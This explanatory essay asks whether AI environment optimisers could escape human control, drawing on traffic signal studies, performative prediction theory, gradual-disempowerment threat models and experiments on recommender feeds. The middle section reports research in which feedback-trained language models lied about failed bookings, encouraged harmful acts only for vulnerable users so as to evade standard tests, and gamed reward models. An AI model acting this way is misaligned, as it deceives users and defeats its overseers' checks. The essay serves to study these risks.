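# Could AI systems that optimise whole environments escape human control over time?

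## What it means to optimise an environment, and what it means to be in control

An optimiser is a system that chooses, from the actions open to it, those that score best on some measure, called its target. Examples include software that times traffic lights to shorten queues, the ranking system behind a video feed, and a program that sets prices in an online shop. Artificial intelligence has made such systems more capable, and companies and governments now use them to shape people's surroundings, including what they read, what they pay and which way they drive home. Much of the writing on AI risk concerns a single very capable system that escapes its operators' control. Another worry is that many systems, each doing roughly what somebody asked of it, could gradually change the conditions of life until people have little say in the outcome, and that there might be no identifiable moment when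 they lost control.

Whether AI systems that optimise whole environments could escape human control depends first on how far their actions reach. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, the agent is the part that learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites this definition from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. By that definition even a thermostat has an environment and acts on it, but it only warms a room and has no effect on the weather that cools the room again.

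A system of this sort is a process optimiser, which adjusts one bounded process towards a target while its surroundings stay the same. An environment optimiser is a system whose actions change the people, prices, routes or rules that produce its future inputs. A system's autonomy is separate from how much it changes its surroundings. Chan and colleagues point out that factory robots run for long stretches without a human operator but affect only the product they are making. A fairly simple program with no long-term plans, such as one that controls traffic signals, can alter a good deal around it.

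### One junction and a whole city

The classic method for timing the signals at one junction, which F. V. Webster published in 1958, takes the traffic on each approach as given and works out how to divide the green time. Most urban signals still run on fixed plans that engineers redo every three to five years, according to *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). Surtrac, a system in Pittsburgh, instead senses approaching vehicles and allocates green time in real time. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) put Surtrac's network at 50 junctions.

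Suppose one piece of software sets a whole city's traffic signals, tolls and parking prices, as well as the route advice on drivers' phones. This system is hypothetical, but researchers already treat several of its parts as optimisation problems. *A GPU-accelerated Large-scale Simulator for Transportation System Optimization Benchmarking* (2024) covers signal timing, congestion charges and the direction of reversible lanes in one simulator.

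Drivers react to a system like this. An early paper on adaptive signals, *Self-Organized Control of Irregular or Perturbed Network Traffic*, left open what happens when the lights and drivers adapt to each other. Later models give mixed results. *Day-to-day dynamic traffic assignment model with variable message signs* (Han, Mascia and colleagues, 2018) modelled route advice on electronic signs in the west end of Glasgow, with drivers who learn from experience how far to follow it. In the simulations, the signs made the network perform worse in the long run, though traffic and compliance settled down.

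Jiang and colleagues simulated 60 days of traffic in downtown Denver, with software controlling 28 junctions and drivers free to change their routes or not drive at all. Each day, drivers' expectation of a trip's cost moved a third of the way towards the cost they had just experienced, and the number of trips fell as the expected cost rose. Under a fixed signal plan, demand and congestion swung widely from day to day. Searching for the best plan again every 15 days gave worse results than searching once. A small correction every day worked best. By day 60, that method held the average delay to ten seconds or less per vehicle at 16 of the 28 junctions, compared with 11 under the plan optimised only once. Because the drivers were modelled by equations, the figures are limited evidence about the real Denver, but the result does count against the claim that an environment that adapts must escape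 its controller.

Each day's traffic counts in the simulation also reflect the effects of earlier signal plans, and even the starting day follows 60 simulated days under the old plan. Researchers can rerun the simulation with the old timings and compare the results. A real council has no copy of its city still running the old timings, so it will find it hard to tell which of the software's changes are improvements.

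No operator sees the whole traffic system. The Denver controller works from estimates of demand, contains no model of how drivers decide whether to travel, and does not control 11 of the area's 39 signalised junctions. In a real city, different organisations also own different parts of the system. *Reducing urban traffic congestion due to localized routing decisions* (2020) notes that most navigation apps minimise the individual driver's travel time regardless of street capacity or what other drivers choose. The signals office and the app company have little reason to share their data on queue lengths and routes with each other.

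The line between systems that optimise an environment and those that don't does not fall neatly between the city system and the single junction. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives a worked example that shows why. Two roads meet at a signal, and 35 vehicles a minute choose between them. Both roads take a minute to drive when empty, but on green the wide road lets through 60 vehicles a minute and the narrow one 30. Drivers always move to whichever road is quicker, so the two journey times end up equal.

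An engineer then applies a traditional rule, dividing the green time so that both roads are equally full relative to capacity. The narrow road is at 98.2 per cent of its capacity and the wide one at 95.3, so the engineer gives the narrow road another 0.3 seconds of green. That makes it quicker, so drivers switch to it and it fills up again. The engineer then repeats the adjustment.

| Retimings so far | Green, narrow road (s) | Green, wide road (s) | Journey time (min) |
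|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 12 | 2.11 |
| 1 | 48.3 | 11.7 | 2.26 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 10.9 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 10.5 | 5.11 |
| 20 | 49.88 | 10.12 | 16.58 |

Every second of green time moved to the narrow road reduces the junction's capacity, because the wide road would have passed twice as many vehicles in that second. The junction can handle 36 vehicles a minute at the start. The retimings push that figure towards 35, the number arriving each minute, at which point the delay has no upper limit. Boyles and colleagues built the case to make a point, so they assumed demand close to capacity and drivers who never misjudge a route. Still, the traffic around the junction changes even though the engineer retimes only that junction and follows the rule correctly each time.

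So the difference is one of degree. If *x* is the signal settings, *F* the traffic and *J*(*x*, *F*) the score, a process optimiser looks for the settings with the best score while *F* stays fixed. But drivers respond to the settings, and traffic settles at a level *F\**(*x*), so the city ends up with a score of *J*(*x*, *F\**(*x*)), which is how Jiang and colleagues write the problem. If *F\** hardly changes with *x*, optimising either score gives nearly the same settings. The more *F\** changes with *x*, the more the software is optimising an environment. The same program could therefore be a process optimiser at a rural crossroads with no alternative route and an environment optimiser in a dense street grid.

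### Setting goals and getting them

Discussions of AI and "loss of control" often don't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises this and proposes a definition. Being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, or a lottery they play fairly, because luck is not reliable. A person, a company or a country can be in control, but always needs some means of acting on the world.

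Chin and colleagues derive four requirements, which are easiest to see from the position of a council that owns the city's traffic software.

The council must be able to set goals and later change them, for example from shorter journeys to cleaner air. An institution can lose this ability even when nothing malfunctions, by spending so much on a single-goal system that it is unwilling to replace it.

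Control requires a working control loop, which means repeatedly sensing a situation, deciding what to do and acting on it. Any of these steps can fail. A bus company that plans its routes from app data will miss elderly passengers who do not use the app. A sound decision can take effect too late. At the two-road junction, the engineer measures accurately and acts promptly, but the decision rule is faulty because it contains no model of how drivers will react. Chin and colleagues draw here on a result from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback, that a good regulator needs a good model of what it regulates. They add that the model must cover the later effects of the regulator's own actions.

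The council also needs requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. The goals of the parts must also fit the goals of the whole. If the parking software is designed to fill every space in the centre while the toll software is designed to keep cars out of it, the two will work against each other however well each performs.

Most definitions of AI loss of control are about the machine instead. Somani and colleagues, whom Chin and colleagues cite, describe situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Other authors write of AI systems that operate outside human control or actively undermine it. The two-road junction shows how these definitions differ from the broader one. The engineer can switch the signal off at any moment, and the signal carries out every instruction, so nobody has lost control of a machine,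 but the goal of shorter journeys still gets further away.

A less artificial example is fake evidence, which AI has made easy to produce but which is still hard for a court to check. Enough of it could overwhelm the court's ability to establish what happened. The court would then have lost control of something important without any AI gaining control of anything. People may also keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directing every AI system involved in it.

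This definition is so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a loss of control, and Chin and colleagues accept that losses in their sense "have existed for a long time". To separate a catastrophe from a nuisance, one also has to ask how much people have lost and whether they can get it back. Watson and Brezovec, in a 2025 work that Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that outsiders can only perturb a complex social system and never control it, in which case there would be no control to lose. The reply is that much of this is a disagreement about framing. A shepherd with a dog does not command each sheep but does get the flock where it should go. If reliable results are the test of control, that seems right, and a council that can reduce congestion when it chooses to has control that it could lose.

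Control is also held by particular people or organisations. When a delivery driver steals the lorry and its load, control passes from the company to the driver. Similarly, the software's supplier might be getting everything it wants from a city while the residents can change very little. Saying that "humans remain in control" would hide that difference.

Control exists at different levels. Chin and colleagues use the *Titanic* to show that a loss at one level may or may not cause a loss at the next. The ship would have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. A council might lose control of one junction and still keep the city's traffic moving. It might also control every traffic signal but no longer be able to decide how many cars enter the city, which is a more serious loss and harder to notice.

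### Sudden loss, gradual loss, and the claim as a chain

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) distinguishes two ways humans could lose control of AI. In a sudden loss, a single highly competent AI takes actions that lead fairly directly to catastrophe. A gradual loss involves many AI systems and no intent. The systems' effects feed into one another as society comes to depend on them, without a single defining event. Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit et al., 2025) is a version of the second kind, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps.

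Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent for gradual loss of control. One very large sell order and the selling by high-speed trading programs that followed wiped almost $1 trillion off US share values. The crash took minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. The case shows how a slow build-up can end in an abrupt failure, but it is not an example of permanent loss of control, because share prices rebounded within the same half hour.

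For environment optimisers to escape human control gradually, several things would have to happen, and they form a chain:

1. The systems reshape the surroundings that produce their own inputs.
2. The changes persist, so that switching a system off does not bring the old surroundings back.
3. The systems act on one another, with results that none of their owners chose.
4. People cannot notice, decide and act in time to change the course.
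5. Institutions stop depending on people, who then lose the leverage that their work, money and consent used to give them.

Each link needs its own evidence. The traffic studies are mainly relevant to the first link, and even there, the city stabilised under one controller in the Denver simulation.

None of the links requires a system that resists correction. Researchers call a system corrigible if it readily lets people correct it or switch it off. The signal at the two-road junction is perfectly corrigible, yet after twenty retimings a two-minute journey takes more than sixteen minutes. A system that was not corrigible would make the fourth link much worse, because people who did notice in time would also have to overcome the system.

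## How a system improves its score by changing the people and conditions it measures

The drivers' response at the two-road junction worked against the engineer, but people's responses can also work in a system's favour. When a video feed predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it puts the clip at the top of the page, where people click more, which makes the prediction more likely to come true. When a navigation app reports an empty road, drivers fill the road and make the report false. Researchers call predictions performative when they influence the outcome they are about.

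The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that statistics alone could never forecast an economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome never jumps as the forecast rises, then at least one forecast must equal the outcome it produces. A forecaster who publishes that value will be right, although people might have preferred a different outcome.

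### Learning and steering

The survey builds on a theory that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) developed for machine learning in *Performative Prediction*. Let θ be a model's settings, such as the weights in a feed's ranking system. Once a company deploys the model, people react to it, and D(θ) is the resulting population, including who uses the feed and what they click on. The distribution map is the rule that links each model to its population. It plays the same role as *F\**(*x*), the traffic that settles under signal settings *x*.

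Risk(θ, D) is the average error of a model with parameters θ on a population D. Ordinary machine learning treats D as fixed and looks for the θ with the smallest error. But a deployed model helps to produce the population it is used on, D(θ), so its error in use is Risk(θ, D(θ)), which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative risk.

Now suppose the company is running a model φ and considers replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the new model's performative risk in two:

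Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The equation is true by cancellation, but it shows that a model can improve its score in two ways. One is learning, which reduces the term before the brackets, the new model's error on the present population. The other is steering, which makes the difference in brackets negative. That difference is the change in error caused by the change in population.

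Suppose a feed has 100 users and makes one prediction for each. Its predictions are right for 90 per cent of one half and 60 per cent of the other, so its overall accuracy is 75 per cent. The company could improve its predictions for the second group to 70 per cent. Or the feed could show material that drives half of the second group away. Either change would raise overall accuracy to 80 per cent, assuming the feed is still right for 60 per cent of those who stay in the second case.

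| Situation | Users | Correct predictions | Accuracy | Error on the original users | Change in error from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Better predictions for the second group | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half of the second group leaves | 75 | 60 | 80% | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Accuracy rises to 80 per cent either way, so a company that looks only at accuracy cannot tell whether its model has become better at predicting users or the least predictable users have left. When users leave, the number of correct predictions falls from 75 to 60, and a company that tracks its audience would notice the loss unless new, easily predicted users took their place. The company could also run the new model on stored records of the original users, but those records show how people responded to the old feed, and some users may have left for reasons unrelated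 to the new one. To separate the new feed's effects from other causes, the company needs a comparison group that still gets the old feed, which a council with a single city does not have.

### Stable models and optimal models

Companies usually deal with a changing population by collecting new data and retraining the model. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, because it is already the best model for the population that results from deploying it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once deployed. A model can be stable without being optimal.

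Perdomo and colleagues give the coin example in a general form. To put numbers on it, suppose a forecaster announces the probability of heads as 0.5 + θ, and the coin then lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. If the forecaster first announces 50 per cent, the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The forecaster then announces 70 per cent to match the results, which raises the true probability to 74 per cent. Announcing 74 per cent raises it to 74.8. With repeated updates, the forecast and the true probability converge on 75 per cent, where the results agree with the forecast.

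That forecast is stable, with an average squared error of 0.1875. A forecaster who announces 83.3 per cent gets a lower error, 0.1833, even though the coin then lands heads only 76.7 per cent of the time. If the exaggerated forecast had not changed the coin, its error would have been 0.1944. But it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, and this steering lowers the error by 0.0111. The forecaster with the best score therefore gives the wrong probability.

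Retraining alone does not find this forecast, because each round treats the latest results as fixed. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can confirm a model is stable using only the data the model produces. To confirm that it is optimal, the company has to know how every alternative would have done with the population that alternative would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in its data counts against it.

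Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the population reacts. The sensitivity, ε, is the most the population can shift per unit of change in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure this shift by the least work needed to reshape the old distribution into the new one. β limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error. γ is the minimum curvature of the error, so a large γ means the error rises steeply as the model moves away from its best settings.

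If the company changes its model by one unit, the population moves by at most ε, the slope of the error changes by at most εβ, and the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. When ε is below γ/β, this last bound is less than one, so each retraining moves the model less than the one before, and the process converges on a single stable model. In the coin example, each correction is a fifth of the previous one. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together, and the gap between them shrinks along with ε.

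If ε reaches γ/β or more, retraining may never settle. The same can happen if the error has no minimum curvature, however weakly the population reacts. In the simplest failure that Perdomo and colleagues describe, the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses a threshold. For example, an app might forecast whether a shortcut will be jammed, with 1 for a jam and 0 for a clear road. If the forecast is below one half, every driver takes the shortcut and jams it; otherwise, they all stay away. If the app retrains on each day's result, its forecasts will alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and every one will be wrong.

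The theorem is a weak guide to today's large neural networks because their error does not have the required curvature. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that relaxes this condition by measuring sensitivity in the model's predictions instead of its settings. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same population, whatever came before it, so the theory leaves out changes that outlast the system.

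If a company only retrained its models, they would still change their surroundings, but nothing would push those changes in a profitable direction. Companies also test several versions on real users and keep the one that scores best. Because these tests measure each version's error or earnings after people have reacted to it, a version can score well by changing how people behave as well as by learning to predict them.

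### Whether a learner takes the chance to steer

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this kind of selection in small experiments. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. They call an incentive to steer present if steering would improve the score, revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually steers. A short-sighted learner might never discover an incentive that is present.

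They built two very simple tests in which a system can improve its score by steering. In one, the learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one particular number, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. The learner can accept a larger error now in return for a smaller one later.

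The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if they cooperate. The learner plays each round against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set up the learner to consider only the current reward, so it should defect every time. Cooperation counts as a failure here, though it is usually welcome in this game, because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its own future conditions.

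Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer training loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best, making small random changes to the copies' learning settings. The task and the score stayed the same, but with large populations the learners now often failed. Replacing learners more frequently also made failure more likely. Each learner still optimised only for the present round, but the outer loop kept whichever learners had ended up in favourable conditions.

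This can also happen without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, on its own and with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the learner settled into cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because it tended to repeat its last move, it usually cooperated when its earlier cooperation had already created good conditions, and the method counted that benefit towards the value of the current move.

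One remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that invests in one copy leaves before the benefit arrives, so another learner receives it. This reduced steering to nearly the level of ordinary learners in both tests. Some steering remained when populations were small and replacement was very frequent, and learners then still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

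Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. There, showing an article at the top of the page raised users' interest in its subject and changed how likely that type of user was to come back. Population-based training made the recommendations accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. The researchers had built this drift into the simulation, so their finding is that population-based training increased it, and only in systems that were already more than 60 per cent accurate.

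These experiments show that engineers can change whether a system steers by changing how they select among versions of it, while leaving its target the same. The models were tiny and the settings artificial, and the results don't estimate how often real services steer.

### Language models that learn from their users

Language models have more ways to influence the person who scores them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a safety-tuned model in rounds. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, another language model rated the conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a user might, and the researchers trained the first model on those ratings. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour. In therapy-style chats, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or be violent. When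 a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then changed the mix of therapy users so that only 2 per cent would reward bad advice. The model learned to recognise those few from details of their character and gave bad advice only to them. It behaved normally with everybody else, so standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

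Only some of these results show the model steering users. Each therapy chat ended after one reply to a user who already wanted the bad advice, so the model exploited these users without changing them. In another setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Their later ratings were higher because Williams and colleagues had programmed them to enjoy the result at first. In this case the model raised its score by changing what users did, although the researchers call the setup unrealistic.

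Filtering the training data only partly helped. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of travelling, which was harder for the filter to detect. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's results on standard tests. Training over conversations of up to ten steps produced no clear increase in harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that long-term steering is hard to learn.

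All the users were simulated, which could exaggerate the problem. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models became misaligned as they competed for simulated audiences, but notes that real people can use outside knowledge and penalise a model for making things up.

Meta's experience with real users is more reassuring in some ways. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company refined the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, and the company tested each against the existing model for a week on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight raised engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth.

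If a new version put off the lightest users, depth would rise, just as accuracy did in the feed example, because depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Breadth would fall, because it reflects how regularly the average user in the whole test group engaged. Losing the least interested users therefore cannot by itself explain an improvement in both. The new version might still have changed what the remaining users want, and a week of engagement figures is not enough to tell whether it did that or offered conversation that people enjoy more.

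The model's main reward came from another model, which had learned the preferences of trained annotators, so Meta did not train it directly to maximise what users did. Meta used predictions of whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up mainly to select training examples. The reinforcement learning optimised one reply at a time, with the earlier conversation held fixed, so it could not reward a reply for changing the user's later behaviour. But choosing between versions of the model based on a week of real engagement can reward such a reply. In this respect, Meta's release process resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' tests, with a team of engineers doing the selecting, but this does not prove that the process produced steering.

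The twelfth version shows that a better score need not mean more influence over people. On conversations from real users, Meta's reward model rated the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7 per cent of the time, well above the usual range, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The chat model had learned to produce replies that the reward model overrated. Meta saw the failure because it was also measuring what people did, and it afterwards aimed to keep that share below 65 per cent.

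Nie and colleagues also found that a version trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations gained 10.6 per cent more depth than one trained on prompts from earlier models. One would expect this if the deployed model shapes the conversations it later learns from, as the distribution map assumes, although changes to the product in the same period may also have contributed.

Feedback can also change a model's audience even when nothing in training rewards that. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which people choose models that suit their politics, each model learns from its own users, and the resulting differences attract even more one-sided audiences. The paper draws on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats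 were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

Törnberg and colleagues took pairs of identical models from three model families and trained one model in each pair on simulated feedback that was 90 per cent Democratic and the other on simulated feedback that was 90 per cent Republican. The two models in each pair then gave different answers to 12 to 41 per cent of 160 new survey questions, chosen because the parties disagree about them. Some of these differences could be random variation from training, but in every run the average difference was in the expected political direction.

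The researchers then simulated the full loop with 5,000 users and four models. Small initial differences between the models grew, and their final order along the political spectrum closely followed their starting order. The gaps widened only if users' responses to politics and models' responses to feedback were strong enough relative to the pull of a shared baseline. The condition ε < γ/β describes the opposite case, where people's reactions are too weak to overcome what holds the model in place, so retraining settles on a stable model.

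Törnberg and colleagues also tried giving each model feedback from randomly chosen users instead of its own audience. Like context swapping, this cuts the link between a model and the people it attracted, and it removed most of the divergence. Pooling everyone's feedback also worked. In a separate test on a small real model, pooling cut the share of differing answers from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent. However, competing companies have little reason to pool their feedback, and somebody would have to decide whose preferences count.

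The evidence is weakest for the step from the models back to the users. The 90/10 split is deliberately extreme, and nobody has shown that people would notice the differences this training produced and switch models because of them. The complete loop has been shown only in simulation. If it does occur in practice, the environment would change without any incentive to steer it, since each model would only be learning from its own users.

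### How far a platform can move its users

A system can only steer if people respond to it, and performative power is a measure of how much they do. Consider every change *f* that a platform could make to its algorithm. For each one, work out how far it would move the behaviour of each user *u* from *z*(*u*), what the user does now, to *z_f*(*u*), and take the average over all users. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

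P = sup over *f* of the average over *u* of E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

Here "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach, and E is the expected value. The investigator chooses which changes to consider and which behaviour to measure, so a platform has no single figure for its power. Under suitable conditions, a platform that could deploy any model could gain at most a constant times P by steering. A platform with no performative power can only learn about people as they are. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a small firm that has to accept the market price, whereas a powerful platform resembles a firm that can set the price.

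Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a form of this power without the platform's help. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the user saw the page. For each new search, it randomly left the page unchanged, swapped two results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months from September 2023, it recorded about 57,000 clicks from 85 volunteers, nearly all on Google.

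The top result lost 42 per cent of its clicks when it was moved down one place, according to the paper's summary. The detailed results show its clicks falling from 43 to 24 per cent of searches, a loss of 44 per cent. It lost more than half when it was moved down two places. On pages with shopping boxes, the top result lost 66 per cent of the clicks it would otherwise have had when it was one place lower with boxes and advertisements above it.

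Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all the orderings they tried were close to stable. A search engine that ranked pages by clicks could therefore put a slightly worse page first and keep it there because it got the most clicks. Relevance still mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did there.

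The volunteers were people whom the researchers knew or contacted directly, so they don't represent all users. But European investigators had reported a loss of similar size for a two-place drop in Britain, which makes the result more credible. The researchers measured single clicks and assumed that altering one page would not affect later searches. The experiment therefore shows that a search engine can redirect attention immediately, but not whether it can change what people want.

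Having power also does not mean using it, though Google did use its power in the Google Shopping case. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion because the search engine had moved rival price-comparison services down the page and displayed its own prominently. The European Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. Google's algorithm steered users, but it did so in the company's interests, and a regulator was able to identify and punish the conduct. The case is therefore better evidence that the owner was powerful than that the system had escaped its owner's control.

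Competition can reduce performative power. In a simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services have none, because users would leave either one as soon as it made them worse off. Real services are seldom so interchangeable. In the same model, a firm's power increases when it can tailor its predictions to each person, an ability that Williams and colleagues' chatbot used against its most vulnerable users.

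Users can also steer the platform. Suppose a fraction α of them agree to add the same hidden mark to their posts, along with the label they want the system to learn. If a fraction ξ of posts would carry the mark anyway, the system gives marked posts the desired label with probability at least 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α. For a mark that appears in one ordinary post in a thousand, 1 per cent of users could succeed at least 90 per cent of the time. The result assumes that the platform learns the best possible predictor from its data and does not try to detect the mark. The users also have to organise themselves, which a platform does not have to do.

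### Steering that people want

Steering is often harmless, and sometimes it is the purpose of the system. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted crash doesn't happen. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that teachers can help them. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that these districts intend their predictions to change the outcome.

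A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is steering people towards good or bad outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two uses of prediction in hospitals. One model estimates which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after going home. Staff follow up those at high risk, and if that keeps a patient well, the prediction turns out to be wrong. Another model estimates which patients are likely to die. If doctors respond by withdrawing treatment from someone who would have survived, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct. An engineer who compared the models only on accuracy would prefer the second, even though acting on its prediction caused a death.

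Fybish and Susnjak report two opposing views of what designers should do about this: welcome performativity and use it for good ends, or model people's reactions and cancel them out. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who set out both views, finds neither satisfactory, because the first allows the designers' values to undermine a model's credibility and the second gives up real benefits.

Cancelling out people's reactions would often defeat the purpose of an environment optimiser. A council that charges drivers to enter the city centre wants them to change their behaviour. If traffic falls as planned and the council can lower the charge when residents object, the software is steering drivers while the council remains in control. But if the software's only goal is to make accurate traffic forecasts, it could improve them by discouraging the trips that are hardest to predict. The council would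 see the forecasts improve and have no reason to ask who had stopped travelling.

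## Why switching a system off may not undo its effects

If a council switches off its traffic software, the signals will return to their old timings the same day, but the city may not go back to how it was. While the software was running, some people took jobs because the journey had become quick, and shops opened on streets that had become busy. The council might also be unable to manage without the software, because the engineers who used to time the signals have left. Lasting changes to the city and dependence on the software can each occur without the other.

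Hysteresis means that a change remains after its cause has gone. The basic theory of performative prediction leaves such changes out, but where they occur, reinstating an old model does not return the population to its earlier state. Testing for hysteresis requires measuring both what happens when people start using a system and what happens when they stop. If the changes are fully reversible, the two effects should cancel out.

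### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, used this choice to measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off, without the company's help.

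The researchers used the polling firm YouGov to recruit people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to the chronological or algorithmic feed for about seven weeks, regardless of which one that person had used before. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and answering a second survey, which 4,965 of them completed. Of these, 1,206 had used the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the algorithmic one. Within each group, the researchers compared the people who had to switch with those who stayed. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

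The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the participants' answers varied.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | 95% interval | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | 0.03 to 0.25 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.02 to 0.20 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.000 |
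| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.03 to 0.21 | 0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.04 to 0.21 | 0.017 |

None of the effects in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither switch detectably changed people's party loyalties or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other.

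The pattern is clearest in the raw answers about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 33.4 per cent of those who stayed on it expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 40.9 per cent of those who moved to the algorithm for seven weeks (the 95 per cent interval for the difference is 1.8 to 13.0 percentage points). That brought the people who moved level with those who had been on the algorithm from the start and stayed, at 41.0 per cent. Leaving the algorithm for seven weeks made little difference, as 40.2 per cent of those who left still expressed anti-Zelensky sentiment.

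If leaving the algorithm reversed the effect of joining it, the combined index of attitudes should have fallen by about 0.12. The estimate was a rise of 0.017, and its reported P value of 0.453 implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. That interval excludes a full reversal, so having too few participants cannot be the whole explanation for the missing effect. Leaving the algorithm did change what people saw. Among the 599 participants who let a browser extension record their feeds at the end, those who left the algorithm saw considerably more posts from news organisations.

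Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts that people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. It also showed 20 per cent more conservative posts, but only 3 per cent more liberal ones. People who switched the algorithm on began following some of the accounts it showed them. Their tendency to follow conservative activists rose by 0.18 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.32), while their tendency to follow liberal accounts did not change significantly.

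The algorithm stops choosing posts as soon as a user turns it off, but the user goes on following the accounts it introduced. To isolate the effect of those follows, the researchers examined participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, including the feeds of people who were not using them. The chronological feeds of participants who had switched the algorithm on held 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had kept it off throughout. The increase was 9.0 percentage points, with an interval of 2.6 to 15.5, so its size is uncertain. Even so, switching the algorithm off at that point would not have restored the chronological feed a user had seven weeks earlier.

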